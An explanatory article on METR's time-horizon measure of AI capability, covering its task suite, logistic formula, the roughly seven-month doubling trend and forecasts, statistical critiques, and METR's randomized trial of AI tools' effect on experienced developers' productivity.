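# METR's case for measuring AI by task time horizons instead of benchmark scores

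## March 2025: the argument against fixed benchmarks and the measure METR proposed

A time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as a length of time. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, with better odds on shorter tasks and worse odds on longer ones. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, focusing on catastrophic risk, proposed the measure in March 2025. Until then, researchers had mostly tracked AI progress with benchmarks.

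A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025, the METR researcher David Rein describes what usually happens to a benchmark. Models do badly when it comes out, developers improve the models, and scores eventually get so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one model from another, which is called saturation. This can happen below 100% because some questions contain errors, and Rein calls that lower limit a "noise ceiling".

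A fixed benchmark can stop distinguishing between the best models, as may have happened with MMLU, an exam-style test with questions from chemistry to law. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it, and the newsletter Understanding AI points out that gaps that small could be random noise. In early 2025 MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped write a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam was released, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%.

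### Three complaints about benchmarks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first object that benchmark tasks are often artificial, with little economic value of their own. This makes a high score hard to interpret. According to METR's blog post announcing the paper, models already outperformed experts on most exam-style problems but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. Rein says that models that can answer Math Olympiad questions are geniuses in some sense but still "kind of idiots".

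Benchmark authors also tend to pick tasks because current models fail them. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam both filtered their questions against the best models of the day. Such filtering makes models look worse next to people than an unfiltered set would. METR has only partly avoided this problem. Its researchers wrote their shortest tasks before seeing any model attempt them, and they did not try to make the longer ones as hard as possible. But Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, acknowledged in a January post for METR (2026) that they mostly build tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two, which leaves room for selection bias.

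Kwa and colleagues say the most critical problem is that each benchmark saturates sooner than the last, and that nobody has a common scale for joining the old ones to the new. If a test is easy enough for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, then o1, its 2024 reasoning model, gets full marks, while the early models score zero on tests that are hard for o1. On METR's tasks of under a minute, GPT-2 scored 40% and o1 scored 100%. On its main set of longer software tasks, o1 scored 54% and GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, scored zero. Because the field lacked what Rein called "a Y-axis", researchers who wanted to compare models many years apart had to line up the benchmarks of different years and judge by eye how much harder the later ones were. People with different expectations came to different answers.

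### What METR claimed for its measure

When METR announced the time horizon, it claimed that the measure can track improvement "over a wide range of capability levels and diverse domains" and that a single result is meaningful by itself. A benchmark score of 60% is hard to interpret without other models' scores, but most people have some idea of what a skilled person gets done in an hour.

METR also explained why a percentage score is usually a poor measure of a model's ability. Most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty. Even a wide range does not help if the questions cluster at certain difficulty levels or if some of them are impossible. If half the questions are trivial and half cannot be solved, every model from the mediocre to the superb will score 50%.

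The claim about "diverse domains" was the weaker of the two, since nearly all of METR's tasks involve software. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 under a new title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

Kwa and colleagues call the time horizon a "continuous metric". Unlike a percentage score, it has no upper limit, and they observe that an AI able to do every task that human experts can do would have an "infinite" horizon. They do not claim that the time horizon cannot saturate. They warn that measuring very long horizons requires difficult tasks that take humans a long time, and that these can be impractical to construct. Any collection of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure, and in 2026 METR did run short of hard tasks.

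Kwa and colleagues credit earlier versions of the idea of rating AI by human working time. In reports from 2020, Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra developed "bio-anchors", a way of forecasting AI from the computing power of the brain. It related the computation needed for training to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks an AI would have to do to transform the world. The closest forerunner is Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). To count as a "t-AGI" in Ngo's sense, a system must outperform most human experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at quick trivia and at recognizing objects in pictures, and a one-month AGI at things like writing large software applications.

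Ngo's definition is very hard to meet because it covers most kinds of thinking and most experts. METR chose a much lower standard that it could measure, which was success half the time on a particular collection of tasks.

### The tasks

The suite of March 2025, which METR labels Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1), has 170 tasks from three sources:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people from one minute to around 30 hours.
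- RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplies seven machine-learning research problems, all rated at eight hours.
- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplies 66 tiny tasks of one to 30 seconds, each a single step of the kind that programmers take all day.

METR wrote the SWAA tasks for this project. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task that takes a person more than a minute, so METR needed very short tasks to measure them. Five examples from the paper show the range of tasks.

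| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a Python script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for 30 times faster, by writing custom code for graphics chips |

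SWAA tasks mostly take between two and 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take longer than four minutes. Few tasks fall in between, so METR can say less about a model's horizon in that range.

METR uses "task" to mean a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split up. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, explains that a thousand one-hour math problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new bug that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

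### The human clock

METR measured how long each task takes by timing people doing it, and each timed attempt is called a human baseline. The paper draws on more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and in 236 of 249 on SWAA. Professionals with about five years of experience on average attempted the longer tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for finishing and for being fast, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. Because a delay of a few seconds would badly distort the SWAA times, METR employees did those tasks on a custom web page whose timer stopped as soon as they answered.

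METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of one times four, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR chose the geometric mean because completion times differ by multiples rather than fixed amounts, and one very slow person would dominate an ordinary average. Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would make the tasks about 25% longer. METR had no usable baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated those times. In RE-Bench, baseliners had a fixed eight hours to do as well as they could, so METR rated every task at eight hours and used the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours as the standard to beat.

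Excluding failed attempts is the most debatable of these decisions. If only fast or lucky people finish a hard task, their times make it look shorter than it is, and the time horizons of models that solve it are underestimated. Kwa and colleagues accept this and trust their ratings of the longest tasks less as a result. They kept the rule because many people failed for reasons that have no bearing on AI. For example, the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to tasks where they could earn money more easily. When Kwa and colleagues ran the same calculation on the human baseliners and included failures, the human time horizon was only about an hour and a half, although baseliners were paid for up to eight hours per task. METR considers that figure artificially low.

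Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, questioned whether time is the right measure. Someone who knows how to solve a separable differential equation may do so about as fast as most people multiply two-digit numbers by hand, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise, because benchmarks already measure how rare the necessary knowledge is, and models do very well on them. He suggested that time is closer to the number of actions a task requires, and so to the ability to complete a piece of work, though he called this speculative. The data give some support for using time. Across the suite, the models' average success on a task has a correlation of −0.91 with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Two models' success rates on the same tasks are less strongly correlated, at about 0.73 on average.

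### Runs and scores

METR tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. It gave most of them the same simple software harness, which lets a model run commands and see the results, and ran each model about eight times on each task. GPT-2 could not work inside the harness, so METR gave it a score of zero on the longer tasks. This seems safe because GPT-3, a much stronger model, also scored zero on those tasks.

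A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to pass or fail. If a task has a continuous score, such as how fast a piece of code runs, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. An agent that gets most of the way to that level therefore fails. With partial credit, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in March 2025, rises from about one hour to nearly two. METR thinks this overstates the model's ability, because averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half the time.

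Before the fit, METR also adjusts for tasks that are near-copies of each other, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. It groups these tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### The formula

For every model METR now has a list of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate. It fits a curve through them:

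p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the predicted chance that the model completes the task, and t is the time the task takes a skilled person. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It equals one half when x is zero, and approaches 1 for large positive x and 0 for large negative x. METR estimates h and β separately for each model, choosing the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most likely.

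The parameter h is the 50% time horizon. When a task's length t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of time matter, so going from one minute to two lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

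Take a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86, and use natural logarithms.

- For a 4-minute task, ln 60 − ln 4 = 2.71. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 2.33, and σ(2.33) is about 0.91. The model should succeed 91% of the time.
- For a 12-minute task, the difference is 1.61, the product is 1.38, and predicted success is 80%.
- For a 4-hour task (240 minutes), the difference is −1.39, the product is −1.19, and predicted success is 23%.

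This model's 80% time horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 80%, is 12 minutes, as the 12-minute line shows. It can also be calculated directly by solving the formula for t. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). With p = 0.8, this is 60 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or 12 minutes. A β of 0.86 makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the gap that Kwa and colleagues report across models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a somewhat steeper curve, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

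Each model's curve has only two parameters, which limits the shapes it can take. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them, and the fit can only account for those failures by flattening the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon. Kwa points out that a model that gets better at the long tasks it usually fails can also end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its curve becomes flatter. Kwa describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought, included as a check on the main result.

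Readers who need dependable work would prefer a 99% horizon, but METR does not publish one. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take around 300 very different tasks in each band of length, with errors in well under 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### What the number does not mean

A model's two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. In its list of frequently asked questions, METR rejects the most common misreading, which is that such a model can work by itself for two hours. An AI agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person, partly because it writes code in one go and has to look up less. The time horizon does not measure how long the agent can keep running.

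METR's baseliners were also skilled people who had never seen the project before, and METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. Someone who knows the code may need far less time. When METR tested some real repairs to its own software, one took the maintainer 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. An employer who takes "two hours" to mean two hours of an experienced employee's work will overestimate the model's ability, perhaps by a lot.

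A model with a two-hour 50% horizon may consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at its repeated attempts on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again after a failure would help only with the last group, and a user cannot tell from the time horizon which group a task belongs to.

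## 2025: the doubling-time claim and how well it stands up

METR's best-known result comes from plotting each model's time horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a horizon of about 2 seconds, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has one of about 110 minutes. In the revised version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues estimate that the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, over those six years. The first version, which stopped at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave 212 days.

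They got the figure by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means a constant doubling time, and a steeper line means a shorter one. Release date accounts for at least 96% of the variation. The two end points alone give a similar answer. The horizon grew from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300 or 11.7 doublings, in the about 2,250 days between the two releases, so each doubling took around 193 days. The fitted figure is a little longer because o3 sits above the line.

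METR tested how much the doubling time depends on the particular tasks by redrawing the task families, tasks and runs at random thousands of times and recalculating it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values plausible given the data, was 166 to 240 days. In the paper's first version, it was 171 to 249 days.

The 80% time horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, though the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. This match is limited confirmation of the trend because, as Thomas Kwa points out in his January 2026 note for METR, the 50% and 80% figures come from the same two-parameter curve and so are not fully independent estimates.

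### Why METR trusts the slope more than any one horizon

A single model's time horizon is much less certain than the trend. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

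The slope of the trend is more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves because most of the error affects all models similarly. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If METR picked tasks that are easy for AI, its estimates would be too long for every model, which would raise the whole trend line without making it steeper. Such a shift also affects forecasts less than an error in the slope would. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving every horizon would delay a one-month horizon by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

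An error that grows with task length is more worrying, because it would change the slope of the trend line, and so the doubling time. METR has reasons to suspect errors in both directions. Ignoring failed human attempts makes long tasks look too short. But in its March 2026 note on modeling assumptions, METR argues that its length estimates for most of the longest tasks are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. It also estimates that 80% of single human attempts take between about a third of and three times the task's true length.

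Kwa answers that even this kind of error would not change the doubling time much, because the task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000. If METR got the shortest tasks right but overestimated the length of the longest by a factor of three, the growth since 2019 would be about 10 doublings instead of 11.7. The doubling time would be about 239 days, still just inside the confidence interval.

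The same error matters more over a short period with only a few doublings. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with noticing that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Signs of faster growth

The first version of the paper contained hints of a speed-up. Both o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run trend line, but METR could not easily tell the gap from noise. The revised paper adds o3, which is further above the line than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006). In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

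Kwa and colleagues suggest that the faster growth may come from training that rewards models for completing long sequences of actions. They think such training is more likely than not to keep growth above the old rate. The speedup could also have been a one-time gain, in which case growth would slow again once developers had used up the easy improvements.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. That is about 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, so reaching it would take about 6.5 more doublings. If each doubling takes 207 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon about 1,350 days, or 3.7 years, after o3's release, in December 2028.

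| Doubling time | Basis | One-month horizon, counting from o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days | Upper end of METR's interval | July 2029 |
| 207 days | METR's estimate | December 2028 |
| 166 days | Lower end of METR's interval | Around April 2028 |
| 135 days | Greenblatt's figure for 2025 | September 2027 |

The revised paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but its discussion section ends the range in mid-2030 and gives a central estimate of mid-2029. These dates are later than those in the table partly because the table counts from o3, which was ahead of the trend.

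All of this assumes that the doubling time stays constant, and we can't tell from the data whether it will. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's results. The curves fit past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. One argument for expecting growth to speed up is that an AI that can do everything human experts can would have an infinite horizon, which constant doubling would never reach. Kwa accepts the argument but says there is little data on how quickly the doubling time would shrink. In the AI Futures Project's well-known forecasting model, plausible values for that rate put the arrival of an automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

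It is also unclear what a one-month horizon would mean in practice. METR's tasks are self-contained and include no back-and-forth with a human, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. The trend therefore cannot show whether an AI with a one-month horizon would need a manager's feedback during such a project.

### Does the trend hold on other software work?

Kwa and colleagues ran several checks on external validity, or how well results on test tasks hold for real work. In the simplest check, they dropped the very short SWAA tasks and used only models from 2023 onward. The doubling time fell to 172 days, within the margin of error of the full result.

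METR then applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but doubled about every 70 days. The comparable figure on its own tasks was 143 days, or 104 in the first version of the paper.

METR has a good explanation for the gap. Annotators guessed the benchmark's task lengths by sorting the problems into four bands. METR converted the lowest band, "less than 15 minutes", to 3.9 minutes. When it timed its own contractors on four tasks from that band, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour band took about as long as the annotators expected. Because the easy tasks were labeled far too short, weak models got horizons that were far too low, which makes growth look faster than it was. A version of GPT-4 from late 2023 had a horizon of about 1 minute on SWE-bench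 Verified and nearly 9 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's horizon was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. The check supports exponential growth but provides little evidence about the rate.

METR also examined whether its tasks were too tidy. Its researchers listed 16 "messiness" factors, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or irreversible mistakes, and counted how many applied to each task. Models did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would predict, and each additional factor reduced success by roughly 8%. But models improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

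This is only partly reassuring, because even the messy group was fairly tidy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

For the last check, METR gave three models a handful of real, recent issues from its own code, and the code's maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the same issues. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but not the maintainers'. The easiest issue for a maintainer, adding simple comments to ten files, took under five minutes, but no model managed it in about 30 attempts.

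The sample is tiny, but the result matters for anyone using the extrapolation. A factor of 5 to 18 equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At METR's rate, that puts the date when AI could replace a month of work by someone who already knows the project 1.3 to 2.4 years later.

### Other kinds of task

Nearly all of these checks involve software. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, with tasks ranging from science questions to self-driving, without running new experiments. For many benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score, so it assumed that success falls with task length about as steeply as on its own suite and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

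| Type of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, math contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate, about two years behind |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

Visual computer use means operating websites and desktop programs as a person would. Clumsy tools may cause part of the lag. OSWorld is one of these benchmarks, and its creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Self-driving improved much more slowly, though METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

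In some fields the measure did not work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this mostly reflects how little a video's length affects the difficulty of the questions. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether o1 could do it. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still did not know why.

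In a comment at Transformer, an AI news site, a critic of the METR graph objected that the agreement between fields proves little, because many of the task lengths are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train hard for all of these benchmarks. METR had already conceded much of this. It expects every benchmark to be easier than the corresponding real work, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. The study is good evidence that software is not an outlier among benchmarks. It also shows that a horizon measured on software can be wrong by a factor of 100 for another kind of computer work.

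### Objections to the statistics

In May 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account of METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

p = (1/2)^(t / h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. This would happen if long tasks were chains of steps in which any one failure ruins the whole task, and it would mean that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

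Ord's formula has one free parameter where METR's logistic curve has two, and he judges by eye that it fits about as well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. That gives 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with the roughly 15 that METR measured. The formula also gives estimates for reliability levels that METR does not try to measure. The 99% horizon would be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 51 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

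People seem to follow a different pattern. METR's human baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives the predicted rate as 6.25%, which is an arithmetic error.) People may be better at correcting their own errors, but Ord notes that mixing strong and weak workers in one group would also make the success rate decline more slowly.

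In its July 2025 study, METR acknowledged that success might well multiply across steps as Ord describes. In March 2026 it tested the Weibull curve, a more flexible version of his formula that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. The Weibull curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve, but a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted them best. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, reasonable choices of curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

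A more basic objection is to using human time as a measure of difficulty. METR's formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian, dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models to fit a flexible curve for how difficulty rises with human time. The curve was close to METR's straight line in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range the time a task takes a person barely predicts how hard it is for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's graph shows them as equal steps.

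Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did on all 12 measures they tried. The difference was largest for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They calculated a score for each model's ability that does not use minutes, and after rescaling it matched METR's graph almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So METR's graph may show very well how fast AI ability has grown, even if the minutes on its vertical axis should not be taken literally. The finding casts more doubt on the extrapolation to a one-month horizon, which lies well past the 30 hours where METR's tasks end. Nobody knows whether the curve stays straight beyond that point.

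METR had raised parts of this criticism itself. In its March note, it called human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty, and Kwa had written in January that a more flexible curve would be better. He gave the shortage of tasks as one reason for not using such a curve. Nguyen and Fithian dealt with the shortage by fitting one curve shape to all the models together.

The remaining weak point was that METR treated each task's human time as exactly known. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of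 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks look too short relative to the easy ones, and the true doubling time could be different. This possible bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

### What Kwa still defends

In his January 2026 note, written before the last two of these analyses, Kwa had already stopped claiming precise horizons for individual models. He still defended a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and, if that trend continues, a one-month horizon in 2030. Neither estimate depends much on whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

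The later reanalyses support him on the first number, as a description of 2019 to 2025. The second already looked too cautious when he wrote it. According to METR's note, horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper came out, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra also came to think her forecast was too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and in January she guessed 24 hours to allow for some acceleration. By early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

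## July 2025 to late 2026: do high scores mean useful work?

In July 2025, METR reported that experienced developers in a randomized trial took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. A model with a time horizon of about an hour, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025, would be expected to save programmers time. METR now thinks newer tools speed developers up, but it has had trouble measuring by how much.

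### The trial

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments in which programmers worked 21% and 56% faster with AI, but both used artificial tasks. In the second, participants wrote a very basic web server to pass tests they could see. Other researchers had studied real work but counted lines of code or changes submitted, and AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done.

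METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do their ordinary work on open-source projects. The developers typically had over a decade of experience and had contributed to these projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions.

Each developer listed real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They submitted the finished work to the project, where another developer usually reviewed it, and reported how long they had spent, including any changes after the review. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited, which took two hours on average.

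Most of the developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI chat window and an agent that can edit files and run commands. They used it mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR gave the developers subscriptions and basic training.

To estimate the effect of AI, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

T is the time an issue took. A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and including it adjusts for how hard the issue was. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, so the 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The coin flips happened to put slightly harder issues in the AI group, so without the adjustment the slowdown would be 34%.

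| | Time with AI compared to without |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. The lower end is close to zero, so the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence that AI did not produce the large time savings that the developers and both groups of experts had predicted.

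The developers' belief that AI had saved them time is also a reason to be cautious about surveys of how much time AI saves. They judged reasonably well how long one issue would take compared with another, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, even after many hours of using it.

### What slowed the developers down

METR used screen recordings of work on 74 issues to label what developers were doing, in steps of about ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. The share they spent doing nothing visible also rose somewhat. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

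Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. Three of the likely causes concern the setting. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of issue they rated themselves expert in. The projects were also large and complex, and developers reported that the AI sometimes made stray edits in unrelated places. Finally, much of what a contributor needs to know was not written down, such as which odd line of code has to stay because older software depends on it, and one developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor.

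The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI code. The fifth likely cause is over-optimism. Using AI was optional, so developers could have stopped if they had noticed the delay, but they thought it was helping.

After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some may have been giving up speed for ease. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though others noticed no difference in effort.

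The slowdown does not seem to come from how METR ran the trial. The slowdown was 24% among developers who used similar editors with and without AI. When METR timed work from screen recordings, it found a 25% slowdown, compared with 24% using developers' self-reported times for the same issues. In 54 recordings of issues where AI was not allowed, METR found three cases of someone using it.

It is less clear whether more practice would have helped. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the rest. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed this person down, and including them brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.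 These comparisons divide a small dataset into even smaller parts, and METR calls them speculative.

In its paper, METR does not claim that AI slows down most developers or that it is no help outside software. METR also leaves open whether later models, or better use of the same ones, would speed up the developers it studied. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code.

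### Passing tests and finishing the job

METR suspected that its scoring method explained part of the conflict between the slowdown and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. METR's time horizons, like most benchmarks, use algorithmic scoring, in which an attempt's success depends only on automatic tests. Under holistic scoring, an attempt succeeds if a person would accept the work for use without changes.

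In August 2025 METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two on 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. Maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each issue alone, in a simple harness, and ran the original human author's tests, which the model had not seen. It excluded attempts in which the model had found the human solution online. The model passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

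METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed the tests. None could be merged into the project's main code without substantial extra work. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had an error in its core function that the human author's tests had missed.

The pass rate is close to the 43% or so that METR's formula predicts for 1.3-hour tasks, given Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. Judged by the tests alone, these issues seem to have been about as hard for the model as METR's own tasks of that length.

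This is some evidence against the rival explanation that the trial's issues were much longer tasks than they seemed, because the developers knew the code so well. On METR's own code, contractors took at least five times as long as maintainers. If outsiders would also need five times as long on the trial's issues, the formula predicts a pass rate of only about 13%, which is below the range given by METR's margin of error. But with 18 issues from two projects, a smaller gap is still quite possible.

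Scoring cannot be the whole explanation either. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each of the 15 submissions, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. Both are well under 1.3 hours, so if the estimates are right, developers should have saved time by starting from the AI's work. METR calls the estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing each submission with the finished human solution, whereas developers in the trial had no such solution and had to find the faults first. Developers also discarded some AI attempts, and one lost at least an hour that way before starting again without AI.

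The unfinished work probably explains why AI saved less time than its test scores implied. But an explanation of why it slowed developers down must also include the hours they spent on failed attempts and the over-optimism that led them to keep trying.

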